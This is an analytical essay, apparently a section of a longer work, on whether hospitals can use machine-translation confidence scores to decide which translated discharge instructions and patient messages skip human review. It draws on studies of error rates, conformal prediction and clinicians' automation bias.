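The Seattle figures describe an older kind of software, and newer systems may well do better. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet translate 100 free-text instructions from a Boston emergency department. Physicians and medical interpreters counted any grade of 3 or lower out of 5 as substandard, a cut-off much like the one the Seattle graders used for errors. One translation got a 3, for rendering "concussion" as "conmoción cerebral", but the team judged it acceptable on review. That left no failures in 100, which is still compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 4%, and the team had refined its prompt on instructions from the same department.

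Evidence on other languages is thinner, and the studies often measure something else. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* tested how well GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 translated 22 patient leaflets into eight languages. The researchers translated each result back into English and used an embedding model to score its similarity to the original (1 means identical). Haitian Creole scored 0.955, Tagalog 0.950 and Spanish 0.954. These scores are encouraging for languages that older software handled badly.

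However, the researchers did not count errors, and they acknowledge that their measures could miss reversed instructions. Professional translations scored only 0.92 to 0.94 on the same test, lower than the AI's average. The test may therefore reward literal translation more than good translation, because literal wording changes less when it is translated back into English. The leaflets were also public, so they may have been in the models' training data. The researchers conclude that their data cannot support relaxing human review of critical documents.

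*Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) compares Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and several language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The tests, run in May and June 2026, used 2,100 sentences in 36 languages, most of them about the COVID-19 pandemic. All the systems did well in widely spoken languages, but Claude did particularly badly in many of the less common ones, and Google usually came first. The scores measure overlap with human translations, so they indicate whether a text is usable, not how often it is dangerous.

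The choice of model mattered in Arabic too. *Large Language Model Translation of BI-RADS Breast Imaging Reports into Arabic* (Alarifi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini, using the same prompt and five breast imaging reports. Fifty radiologists graded the output without knowing its source. Gemini averaged at least 4 out of 5 in 40% of evaluations, DeepSeek in 34% and GPT-5 in 6%. All 15 translations kept left and right correct. Five reports are too few to estimate how often any model makes a dangerous error.

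Some apparent disagreements arise because researchers count different units. *Beyond translation* describes a 2025 evaluation in which more than 90% of sentences in Chinese discharge instructions were free of errors that could affect understanding, while in Seattle 52% of sections contained an error. These results are closer than they look, because if 10% of sentences are faulty, independently of each other, 34% of four-sentence sections contain at least one faulty sentence. Other disagreements are harder to explain. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, a translator found no harmful errors in three AI tools' Vietnamese versions of four instructions, although Google Translate and Microsoft Copilot both produced harmful errors in Albanian. A hospital has to measure its own value of *p* rather than take it from a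 published study with a different system, texts and graders.

### Why a cut-off stops working

A band's error rate can change for two reasons. The overall error rate may change while the scores still separate faulty from sound texts as well as before, as in the comparison of Spanish and Vietnamese. The hospital can correct for this fairly easily, because it needs only the new overall rate to recalculate the risk in the band. Alternatively, the scores that faulty or sound texts receive may shift, so that 0.95 no longer means what it did. The hospital then needs a new sample of texts with both scores and expert judgements.

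In *Multi-Method Validation*, Claude's translations had an average similarity score of 0.987 and Gemini's averaged 0.921. When the same translations were compared with professional ones using COMET, the two models scored almost equally, at 0.874 and 0.876. A similarity cut-off of 0.95 would have released most of Claude's translations and sent most of Gemini's to review, despite no clear difference in quality. A hospital that set its cut-off using Gemini's output and then switched to Claude would release far more text than it intended.

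Document type had a similar effect, with cancer leaflets averaging 0.984 and vaccine leaflets 0.919. A hospital also cannot assume that one correction for difficult documents will work in every language. In *Comparing Large Language Models and Traditional Machine Translation Tools* (2026), Li, Zhou and colleagues had six systems translate a simple summary for a patient and a complex letter between clinicians. Scores on the complex letter fell sharply in Chinese, held up in Vietnamese and rose in Arabic. The study used one document of each type and only automated measures, so it suggests that the effect of difficulty may vary by language but can't reliably estimate by how much.

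The model can also change without any decision by the hospital. Bansal and colleagues ran the same sentences through Microsoft's service in 2023, 2025 and 2026. Its translations out of English got worse in almost every language in 2025 and improved in nearly all of them in 2026, but translations into Somali and Tagalog got significantly worse that year. A hospital still relying on error rates it had measured in 2023 would have had the wrong rates in both 2025 and 2026, and might not have known. Seibold and colleagues, for example, could report only the date they used DeepL, because the company does not give users a fixed version number for each request.

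Even a deliberate upgrade can make translations worse. In the 2026 test, GPT-5.4-mini could translate into Kurmanji, a variety of Kurdish, but the larger GPT-5.4 wrote every sentence in Sorani, a different variety. A hospital that moved to the larger model and kept its old cut-off would be relying on the scoring software to detect the wrong variety, and it could not tell from its old sample whether the software would do so.

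Recalibration means repeating the measurement for each relevant combination of language, text type and model version. Experts check a sample of texts from that combination, and the hospital works out the error rate at each score. It then sets a new cut-off or decides that no cut-off is good enough. If the scores barely separate faulty from sound Somali sections, recalibration will mostly show that every band contains too many errors.

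### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction uses checked examples to give a guarantee about new ones, without assuming that scores follow a normal curve or any other particular distribution. Zerva and Martins (2023) applied it to translation quality scores in *Conformalizing Machine Translation Evaluation*, aiming for a range around each predicted score that would contain the human rating 90% of the time.

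The method starts with a calibration set of *n* translations that people have already rated. For each one, the software takes the gap between the predicted and the human score and divides it by the model's own estimate of its uncertainty. It sorts the *n* results and takes the one in position (*n* + 1) × 0.9, rounded up. With 999 translations, that is the 900th smallest. For a new translation, the software multiplies this value by the model's uncertainty and adds and subtracts the result from the predicted score. If α is the error rate that the user will tolerate, here 10%, then:

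1 − α ≤ P(the range contains the human rating) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1)

The upper limit applies when no two results tie. The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration texts and the new text are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Spanish discharge instructions from one ward, translated by one model version, may come close to meeting this condition. Scoring a Somali instruction against a Spanish calibration set breaks it, and so does scoring any text translated after a model update against the old calibration set.

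The correction worked well on average. One common way of estimating uncertainty, which reruns the network with random parts switched off, gave ranges that contained only 24% of the human ratings. The conformal step made these ranges about eight times as wide, which raised the share to 90%. But the share varied widely by language pair and translation quality. It was 98% for English to Chinese, 81% for Tamil to English, and less than half for the worst translations.

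Calibrating each language pair separately brought every pair to between 89% and 92%. Calibration was much harder for the worst translations. Software can identify a text's language directly, but it can only infer a translation's quality from the predicted score. That inference is wrong for bad translations that score well, which are the ones a hospital most needs to find. Zerva and Martins also used a version of COMET that needs a human translation for comparison.

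A range around a quality score is still not a decision about review. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) comes closer, although its subject is the translation of English requirements into temporal logic, a formal language for stating what a system must do and when. It uses a related method, conformal risk control, to choose which translations to accept without review. In its standard form, the method accepts as many texts as it can while keeping:

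(accepted errors in the calibration set + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

This limits the chance that a text is both accepted and wrong, averaged over all texts, including those that go to review. It does not limit the error rate among accepted texts, which is the rate that matters to a patient given an unread translation. In the Spanish illustration, 2.8% of all sections (28 of 1,000) are both unread and faulty, but 4.0% of the unread sections are faulty. The gap grows as the share of texts released unread shrinks. If a hospital promised a risk of 2% and released only 10% of its texts unread, up to a fifth of those could be faulty without breaking the promise.

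The formula also sets a minimum sample size. Even with no accepted errors, the left side is at least 1/(*n* + 1), so a limit of 1% needs at least 99 checked texts and a limit of 0.1% needs 999. The limit holds on average over many possible calibration sets, so a hospital with an unlucky sample can exceed it.

### Probability and severity

Suppose one translated line has a 20% chance of awkward wording and another has a 1% chance of a wrong dose. A score that measures only the chance of error puts the awkward line first for review. Ranking by expected harm, the probability of an error multiplied by the harm it would do, can reverse the order. If a wrong dose is 100 times as harmful as awkward wording, the dose line has an expected harm of 1.0 and the awkward line 0.2. The dose line should come first whenever a wrong dose is more than 20 times as harmful, and few clinicians would dispute that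 it is.

The same reasoning gives each kind of error its own cut-off. Review is worthwhile when:

probability of error × harm of error > cost of review

Suppose awkward wording does a harm of 1, a wrong dose does a harm of 100, and the effort of a review counts as 0.5 on the same scale. A line that might be awkward is then worth reviewing only if the chance of a problem exceeds 50%, whereas a line that gives a dose is worth reviewing if the chance exceeds 0.5%. A single cut-off for both would either let through dangerous doses or fill the review queue with clumsy sentences.

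The Seattle severity scale shows some of what the weights have to cover. A translation of "lethargy" as "excessive sleeping" got a 4, for an unclear effect on care. A translation that told patients to expect "changes in poetry" after surgery, instead of "changes in sensation", got a 2. The 7% figure for Spanish combines grades 1 to 3, so it counts an error that delays a phone call the same as one that harms a child. The grades also rank errors without measuring how much worse one is than another, so a hospital that needs weights has to set them with its clinicians and, ideally, its patients.

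Weighting also has practical difficulties. Most scores give one number for the chance of any error, so the hospital would have to score doses separately or treat every line containing a dose as high-harm. The very low cut-offs are hard to verify, because conformal risk control needs at least 199 checked texts to certify a risk of 0.5%, even if none contains an accepted dose error.

### What local validation costs

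A defender of confidence tiers could accept most of this but reply that it describes careless use. If a hospital checks its own texts in each language and keeps the model version fixed, it can measure the error rate in every band, and premise 2 holds as long as those conditions do. This reply is largely right. Separate calibration did repair the language differences that Zerva and Martins found. A hospital can also keep a model version fixed for a while by running it in its own cloud account, which the Boston team recommends over a public chatbot.

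For Spanish, the time needed to build a calibration set is easy to justify. Zerva and Martins cite about 1,000 examples as a reasonable size and required at least 200 in each subgroup. At the pace of Brewster and colleagues' linguists, a 55-word section takes about five minutes to correct, so 1,000 sections would take about 87 hours. With the illustrative cut-off, the hospital would save that much reading time after about 1,400 further sections, or only a few days at 100 instructions a day. The sample would also give a reasonably precise error rate. If 28 of 707 unread sections were faulty, the true rate in the band would probably be between 3% and 6%. With 200 sections in total, the range would be about 2% to 9%.

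Collecting enough text takes much longer for a rare language. A hospital that discharged two patients a month who read only Khmu, each with an instruction of 243 words (the median length in Seattle), would need more than nine years to collect 1,000 sections and nearly two years to collect 200. The model would almost certainly change in the meantime. Pooling texts from many hospitals would be faster, and Martos and colleagues call for hospitals to share their translated documents. But other hospitals' texts may differ in style and content, which weakens exchangeability. Machine-translating a test set from English is a poor shortcut, because models in *HealMed* scored differently on machine-translated questions than on expert-reviewed versions.

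The scoring software may be weak in the same languages. Bansal and colleagues avoided COMET when judging whether translations were usable, because it does not adequately support many of the less common languages in their test. So a hospital could spend two years on a Khmu sample and then find that the scores do not separate good translations from bad ones.

The hospital would also gain little from validating a cut-off for Khmu, which would take far longer than correcting both Khmu instructions in full, about 45 minutes' work a month at the linguists' pace. If the hospital can find a qualified Khmu translator, that person should read everything. Without one, nobody can check the sample either, so the hospital cannot know how accurate high-scoring Khmu text is.

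## Whether reviewers catch the errors they are sent

The worked examples of cut-offs assumed that translators fix every error in what they read. Real reviewers miss some, so the share of errors that a tiered scheme catches is a product:

share of errors caught = share the cut-off sends to review × share the reviewer notices

The illustrative cut-off sent 60% of faulty Spanish sections to a translator. If the translator notices 80% of the errors in those sections, the scheme catches 48% of all errors. If the translator read every section with the same skill, they would catch 80%. The table applies this calculation to the 70 faulty sections in the example.

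| Share the reviewer notices | Errors fixed with tiers, of 70 | Errors fixed with full review, of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 34 | 56 |
| 50% | 21 | 35 |
| 33% | 14 | 23 |

Defenders of premise 4, that reviewers catch the errors in what they are sent, can reply that people read more carefully when they have less to read. If so, tiered review could catch as many errors as full review, but a reviewer who notices half the errors when reading everything would have to notice 83% of those in the smaller set. If full review already catches more than 60% of errors, tiered review cannot match it however carefully reviewers read, because the cut-off sends them only 60% of the errors.

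The rule slightly underestimates how many errors tiered review catches if the errors that get low scores are also the easiest to see. "Clonazepam-am-bridge" looks wrong to anyone, while a fluent mistranslation can get a high score and also escape the reader's notice. Suppose a translator notices 90% of the errors in flagged sections and 65% of those elsewhere. Full review still catches 80% of all errors, but tiered review catches 54% instead of 48%.

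### Translators correcting machine drafts

The best evidence that review works comes from an October 2025 study by Brewster and colleagues. They had 20 free-text discharge instructions from a children's hospital translated into six languages and compared three versions in each language: ChatGPT-4o's translation, the same translation corrected by a professional linguist, and a professional translation. Twelve linguists, 16 clinicians and 14 family caregivers rated the versions from 1 to 5 without knowing which was which.

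The effect of correction was clearest in Armenian. ChatGPT-4o's drafts averaged 2.4 for overall quality before correction and 3.9 after it, compared with 3.6 for the professional translations. To raise a draft by 1.5 points, a linguist would almost certainly have to find much of what was wrong with it.

| Language | Minutes to correct a draft | Minutes for a professional translation | Overall quality of corrected drafts |
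|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 3.5 | 18.0 | Similar to professional |
| Armenian | 11.2 | 13.0 | Higher |
| Bengali | 7.5 | 13.5 | Higher |
| Chinese (simplified) | 7.4 | 18.8 | Similar |
| Somali | 3.9 | 21.0 | Similar |
| Spanish | 9.0 | 16.5 | Higher |

Across all six languages, correcting a draft took an average of 7.1 minutes, compared with 16.8 for a professional translation. Raters preferred the corrected drafts 46.5% of the time and the professional translations 28.4% of the time.

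The time saved in Armenian was not statistically significant. Somali had the largest time saving, but raters scored the corrected drafts lower than the professional translations on fluency and on how much information they preserved. Those scores were still high, and there was no clear difference in the other ratings.

The two exceptions may be connected. Raters had given ChatGPT-4o's uncorrected drafts their lowest marks in Armenian and Somali, so both groups of linguists started from weak text. The Armenian linguists spent nearly three times as long on each draft and produced a better translation than the professional one. The Somali linguists may have left in wording they should have changed. This is only a guess, because different people worked in each language, and the Arabic linguists were just as quick without any loss of overall quality.

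The study does not test confidence tiers, because a linguist corrected every text. If anything, it supports having a translator read everything, which now costs less than it used to. The ratings also don't show what share of the errors the linguists noticed, since a translation can average 4.5 and still contain a wrong dose. The linguists worked at about ten words a minute, so their results may not apply to a hospital like Children's Hospital Los Angeles, where interpreters appear to check 100 to 200.

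### Physicians approving drafts in English

Physicians did much worse in a simulation by Biro and colleagues, *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). Twenty primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained serious errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one draft misspelled a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed the urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

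epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to fix each error. PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the average physician missed two thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one physician fixed all four. Yet 90% said afterwards that they trusted the drafts, and 75% thought they were safe to use.

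If reviewers notice a third of errors and the cut-off sends them 60% of faulty texts, they catch 20% of all errors. They would catch 33% if they reviewed every text, so most errors would reach patients under either policy.

An edit is also poor evidence that a physician checked the draft. Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four per draft made edits but left the error in. A hospital that counted edited drafts as properly reviewed would have included these faulty ones.

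Part of the difference from the translation study is probably due to the task. A translator can check the draft against a source text that has the correct content. Two of the four drafts here failed because they missed an emergency, so the physician had to work out from the patient's message what the reply should have said. Five of the 20 physicians caught the error in the reply about the sick child, which gave general advice on stomach viruses and may read well to someone checking only the draft.

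The simulation was small, and all 20 physicians worked from drafts. Some might have missed the same emergencies when writing a reply from scratch, so AI may not account for the whole failure rate.

Clinicians also ignore many drafts. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), a study of access logs from a New York health system, 75 health professionals used 19.4% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that adoption was also low in real-world pilots and that nearly all drafts needed edits before sending. Physicians who discard a draft and write their own reply don't pass on its errors. But this protection may weaken as drafts improve. In New York, use rose from 12% to 20% after the health system refined its instructions to the software.

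The same studies cast doubt on how much time the drafts save. Time savings in the pilots were inconsistent, and the New York system gave staff more to read by drafting a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. Errors can also take up doctors' time, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians.

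Summaries of hospital stays show a similar pattern. NYU Langone Health in New York piloted an AI tool that drafted summaries for 100 general medicine admissions. A resident (a doctor in training) edited each draft, and a senior physician reviewed the result. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that residents changed a smaller share of the AI summaries than of physician-written ones, but the senior physicians flagged more inaccuracies in the AI summaries. A hospital that judged the tool by how little residents edited would have thought the AI summaries were better.

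The residents may have trusted the drafts too much, or the AI drafts may have had more errors to begin with. Either way, the first reader missed errors, and a second reader found some of them. The senior physicians also rated the AI summaries higher for completeness, so the summaries had some benefit despite the extra errors.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. To measure it, researchers have to know what a person would have decided without the machine.

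In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians each answer 16 questions about skin disease. After answering each question, the physicians saw the answer from an AI assistant called CORA, with its cited sources, and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

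In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physician gave up the right answer in 17 of them, about a third. Reviewers of a draft may be more easily misled, because they see the machine's version before forming their own.

Pathologists have been harder to mislead. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias in its purest form in about 7% of cases. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) includes a randomised trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and 12 of these met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. A pathologist looks at the tissue as well as the prediction, so they can see the evidence against a wrong answer. Translators with the source text can also see such evidence, unlike a physician skimming a reply.

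Reviewers may also miss errors more often when errors are rare. Biro and colleagues suggest that their physicians grew less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. That is plausible, since a reviewer who has just read ten sound drafts has reason to expect another. But errors were common in their simulation, appearing in four of the 18 drafts. In the lung trial, only 2.3% of predictions were wrong, and pathologists were rarely misled. The tasks are too different for this comparison to show whether rarity affects vigilance, and neither study varied the error rate to test it.

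If reviewers do miss errors more often when errors are rare, tiers would help below the cut-off and hurt above it. In the Spanish example, 7% of all sections are faulty, but 14% of those below the cut-off are, so the translator would find errors more often there and might stay more alert. Above the cut-off, only 4% are faulty, and a hospital that asked for a quick read of those sections would make its reviewers most likely to stop looking for errors.

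There is little direct evidence that reviewers do better when they have fewer texts to check. In the Spanish example, the translator reads 293 sections instead of 1,000, so they could spend more than three times as long on each. *Stuck on Suggestions* tested time pressure and found no change in how often automation bias occurred, though it may have had too few cases to detect one. Under time pressure, however, pathologists' answers moved closer to the AI's wrong ones. More time per text might therefore make errors less severe, but this is weak evidence for the large improvement that tiers would need.

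### Quality labels and back-translation

A "high confidence" label may lead a reviewer to check the text less carefully. The closest evidence on medical translations is still the 2023 experiment by Mehandru and colleagues, which included the epilepsy sentence. They asked 65 physicians who knew no Chinese to decide whether to give each of 28 translated sentences to a patient. All the physicians first judged the sentences without help. Then 30 judged them again with the quality label from COMET-QE, and 35 with a back-translation into English.

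The label improved decisions overall. Physicians gained points for right decisions and lost points for wrong ones, with more points at stake when they were more confident. The average score rose from 11.2 to 19.6 in the label group, but only from 7.9 to 8.6 in the back-translation group.

Back-translation did far better on the harmful sentences, as these examples show.

| Sentence | Clinical risk of the translation | Right decisions with back-translation | Right decisions with label |
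|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and three drugs | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained the patient's knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids to stay hydrated | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Explanation of a fainting episode | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Painkiller, with a warning not to drink or drive | Moderate | 71% | 43% |

COMET-QE put both high-risk translations in its middle band, so the physicians read that each retained most of the source's meaning. Given that label, nearly half would have handed over the faulty antibiotic instructions. The epilepsy sentence got the lowest label, and most physicians refused it. They seem to have followed the label, which is reasonable for someone who can't read the translation, but it means their decisions could be only as good as the software's labelling. Of the nine translations with at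 least a moderate risk, COMET-QE labelled two as fully consistent with the source.

The experiment compared the label with another aid, so these figures do not show that physicians would have caught more harmful errors with no aid. Physicians still trusted the label more, rating their confidence in using the quality-estimation system in clinical work at an average of 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.6 for Google Translate in the back-translation group.

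Which aid is better depends on what happens to a text the physician refuses. If a translator corrects it, a false alarm wastes a few minutes, so back-translation's advantage on dangerous sentences matters more. If the patient gets nothing, refusing a good translation also does harm, so the label's better overall score matters more.

Chanda and colleagues found a related effect with citations. They asked physicians whether CORA's sources supported its answer. In cases where the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 when no source seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did.

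CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the physicians thought its citations supported the answer, and on 65.8% of the others. A high-confidence band would work the same way, because people learn to trust a signal that is usually right and are then unlikely to notice when it is wrong. But the numbers here are small, and the researchers did not assign the support at random, so a physician who found a wrong answer convincing may also have judged its sources generously.

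Confidence signals have been tested more directly in diagnosis. Sheikh, Alizai and their co-workers randomised 72 physicians in a trial of a "nudge" against automation bias, using advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on six patient cases. The nudge combined colour-coded confidence signals for each case with information about the model's baseline accuracy, according to DecenTrialz's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Because physicians got both together, the trial can't isolate the effect of the colours.

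None of these experiments tested qualified translators with both texts on the screen, who have less need of a label and may pay less attention to it. A hospital can also avoid the risk by hiding the score from the translator. The software can still use the score to choose which texts to send, then shuffle them so that their order doesn't reveal which band each came from.

### When the model abstains

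A scheme based on confidence can also withhold output. A portal system might draft a reply when its confidence is high and otherwise leave the physician to write one. Developers usually assume that physicians who get no draft do as well as they would without any AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*.

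The clinicians decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, using descriptions based on 45 real cases. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of them or none, and each condition has its own standard treatment. Every clinician judged three cases alone and then six with an AI model that scored the likelihood of each condition. The model showed 125 clinicians all its predictions, including the wrong ones. It showed the other 134 the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. The table covers the decisions where the model's prediction was wrong, plus a few where the prediction was correct but the researchers hid it to imitate an imperfect system.

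| | Clinician alone | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians did not give | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions stopped clinicians from giving more unneeded treatments than when they worked alone, but they still left out more needed ones. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Alternatively, the displayed predictions may have drawn attention away from the conditions without one.

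The increase in missed treatments was 13 percentage points among clinicians who had not used decision-support software before and 2 points among the others. The researchers did not test this difference statistically, and the experienced group also included more physicians and fewer nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Training might help, but this comparison cannot establish that.

The study has some weaknesses as evidence about abstention. The drop in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant. Clinicians always did the unaided cases first, so fatigue may have affected the later ones, although it would not explain why unneeded treatments stayed level. On the other hand, the researchers used the correct diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. No working confidence score could do this, so a real system would still show some wrong predictions.

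Treating a patient also differs from correcting a text, and a translator who receives a low-scoring document still has the draft to work on. The result applies most directly to a portal that leaves some replies blank. It is also a reason to worry about showing a translator only the doubtful sentences in a discharge instruction, since the translator may focus on whatever the software displays.

### Aids that show reviewers where to look

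After quality labels, researchers tested aids that help people find errors themselves. In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) recruited 73 English speakers who knew little Spanish and were not clinicians. Each participant decided whether 20 Spanish translations of COVID-19 information were safe to share with a neighbour, first without help and then with one of four aids. The translations contained planted errors, some trivial and some serious, and bilingual annotators had judged ten safe and ten in need of review.

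| Aid | Correct decisions with the aid | Right decisions that became wrong, as a share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors | 64.7% | 10.0% |
| Written assessment by a language model | 69.3% | 13.3% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% |
| Table of questions and answers | 76.5% | 7.8% |

Every aid except highlighting produced a statistically significant improvement. For the question table, a language model wrote questions about the English text, such as how often to do something. The software then answered each question twice, once from the English and once from the back-translation, and showed the answers side by side. When the answers differed, the participant knew which part of the translation might be wrong.

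This method could help with omissions, which are hard to detect with most confidence scores. The questions come from the source, so if the translation drops a warning, the second answer should be missing or wrong. However, the software generated fewer than three questions per text on average, and the method can't reveal errors in anything the questions don't cover. Both the table and plain back-translation also miss a mistake in the first translation when the second happens to repair it.

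The poor result for highlighting probably doesn't apply to translators, because the participants could not read the Spanish text in which the software marked words. When the software found no errors, it displayed a message stating this, which works much like a high-confidence label. A translator or bilingual radiologist using the Heidelberg edit predictor could judge a highlighted phrase immediately, though they might also skim the unmarked text.

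Even with an aid, most groups in Ki and colleagues' experiment were better at recognising good translations than bad ones. Participants rated the written assessments as helpful as the question tables, but the assessments led them to change more right decisions to wrong ones than any other aid did. In diagnosis, *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and pictures explaining the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

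After its pilot, NYU Langone linked every fact in an AI-written summary to the clinical note it came from, so that a physician can check a dose or a date without searching the record. This use of links is more modest than CORA's, which requires a physician to judge whether a textbook passage supports a diagnosis. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study thought that only 61% of CORA's citations supported its answers. Checking whether a note contains a particular dose is simpler, and a physician is less likely to see support that isn't there.

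The links help only if physicians open them, and a summary full of links may look verified to a physician who doesn't. Each link is also attached to something in the summary, so the links can't show an allergy that the AI left out.

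## Combining risk, language and score, and auditing what goes unread

Finally, the argument for confidence tiers assumes that the time saved gives patients something they would otherwise lack. For many patients with limited English, that is a text they can read on the day they leave hospital.

### The cost of delay

Even a flawless translation is of little use to parents if it arrives days after they have to start an asthma plan. *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare* (Lopez, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) reports that many health systems have too few translators to meet demand, and some patients never get the material in their own language.

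The 20 Spanish-speaking caregivers in *Understanding language barriers within patient portals* all wanted the portal in their own language. Their workarounds included running text through translation software and asking children or other relatives to translate. When a hospital holds back an unchecked translation, these families make their own with a tool the hospital didn't choose, and nobody at the hospital sees the result. This is the best argument for reviewing less. In its *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, UC San Diego asked for restrictions on AI translation tools to be lifted.

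Some clinicians, by contrast, think that giving no translation is often better than giving an incorrect one, according to research by Mehandru and colleagues cited in the review *The patient-safety implications of AI-based communication with migrants in general practice*. A parent who can't read an English sheet may ask someone for help, but has no reason to ask about a mistranslation that reads fluently.

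Which view is right depends on the language. Leaving aside the mistakes that families make even with a correct text, an unread translation is better than none when:

chance of an important error × chance that the family acts on it < chance of a serious mistake with no readable text

In Seattle, about a quarter of the AI's Spanish instructions and nearly all of its Somali ones had an error that could affect care. If families acted on one in four of these errors, an invented figure, unread translations would lead about 6% of Spanish-speaking families and 24% of Somali-speaking families into a mistake. To justify sending translations unread in both languages, going without a translation would have to be four times as dangerous for Somali-speaking families as for Spanish-speaking ones.

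Software often translates worst into the languages with the fewest translators, so the case for skipping human review because translators are scarce is strongest where unread text is least safe. Newer models may be narrowing this gap in quality between languages. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* raises the concern that the federal rule limits access for speakers of languages with few qualified translators, and it raises the possibility of judging translations by measured performance instead. But its evidence for rare languages consists only of automated scores.

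The number of people who speak a language is also an unreliable guide to how accurately it will be translated. *Beyond translation* describes an evaluation of discharge instructions in which sentence accuracy in Russian, a widely spoken language, was about 89% for GPT-4 and 80% for Google Translate, compared with more than 90% in Chinese. Up to 6% of the Russian instruction sets contained potentially harmful errors.

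A hospital can also get much of the time saving while still having people review every text. Brewster and colleagues' linguists corrected more than two machine drafts in the time one professional translation took. At their pace, correcting 100 short instructions a day takes about 12 hours, or two translators, so a hospital with two translators doesn't need confidence tiers for those texts. The fifth premise is most convincing for Spanish, in a hospital that already uses machine drafts and still can't keep up.

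### Three designs and three texts

Suppose a hospital has three machine translations and a cut-off score of 0.90 for release. The scores and errors in this example are invented.

- A Spanish appointment reminder scores 0.62 because it is full of clinic names and abbreviations. The translation is fine.
- A Somali asthma plan scores 0.93, but the software has swapped the daily inhaler and the rescue inhaler.
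- A Spanish insulin instruction scores 0.96, but it has lost the "not" in "do not inject this dose if you skip the meal".

The table shows how closely someone would check each text under three designs.

| Text | Score alone | Consequence tier alone | Consequence and language first, score can only raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish reminder | Full correction | None | Quick read |
| Somali asthma plan | None | Full correction | Full correction, then a second expert |
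| Spanish insulin instruction | None | Full correction | Full correction |

If texts are chosen for review by score alone, the translator corrects a harmless reminder while both dangerous texts go out uncorrected. Real scores won't usually rank texts this badly, but nothing in the design prevents it.

The consequence tier sends both dangerous texts to a translator. The Somali plan gets no more attention than the Spanish instruction, although the Somali draft is more likely to be wrong and probably needs more corrections. The tier also leaves every reminder unread, including any with a clinical instruction in a free-text box.

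The combined design uses two rules. The hospital sets a minimum depth from the type of document and the language. The score can then add to that minimum, but can't reduce it:

review depth = the greater of (depth set by consequence and language, depth set by score)

Here the score can only trigger extra review. Even if the score is useless, each text still gets the review it would have had without one, so the hospital doesn't depend on the score ranking errors well or on a band's error rate staying the same. It does depend on having put its documents and languages in the right tiers.

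This design still misses errors in reminders that score well, and errors that reviewers overlook. False alarms can also harm patients, for example if low scores send a translator 50 reminders a day and the translator then hurries through the insulin instructions. The hospital can avoid that by having the translator finish the mandatory texts first. A second Somali expert may not be available for days, so the hospital needs a fallback, such as having an interpreter go through the plan with the family by phone before they leave.

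The combined design gives up most of the saving from confidence tiers, since only low-consequence texts go out with less than full correction. In the United States, though, the federal rule already prevents most of that saving on translated clinical text. Where the law allows it, a hospital could lower the minimum level of review for one document type in one language after checking enough of those texts.

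Lopez and colleagues propose a similar order for introducing machine drafts. A hospital would start with documents and languages that the model handles well, such as routine Spanish discharge summaries, and leave difficult ones, such as Korean consent forms for surgery, to human translators. It would use machine drafts more widely as evidence accumulated. A translator would still finalise every draft, so the language and document type would determine only whether software writes the first version.

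### Auditing the unread texts

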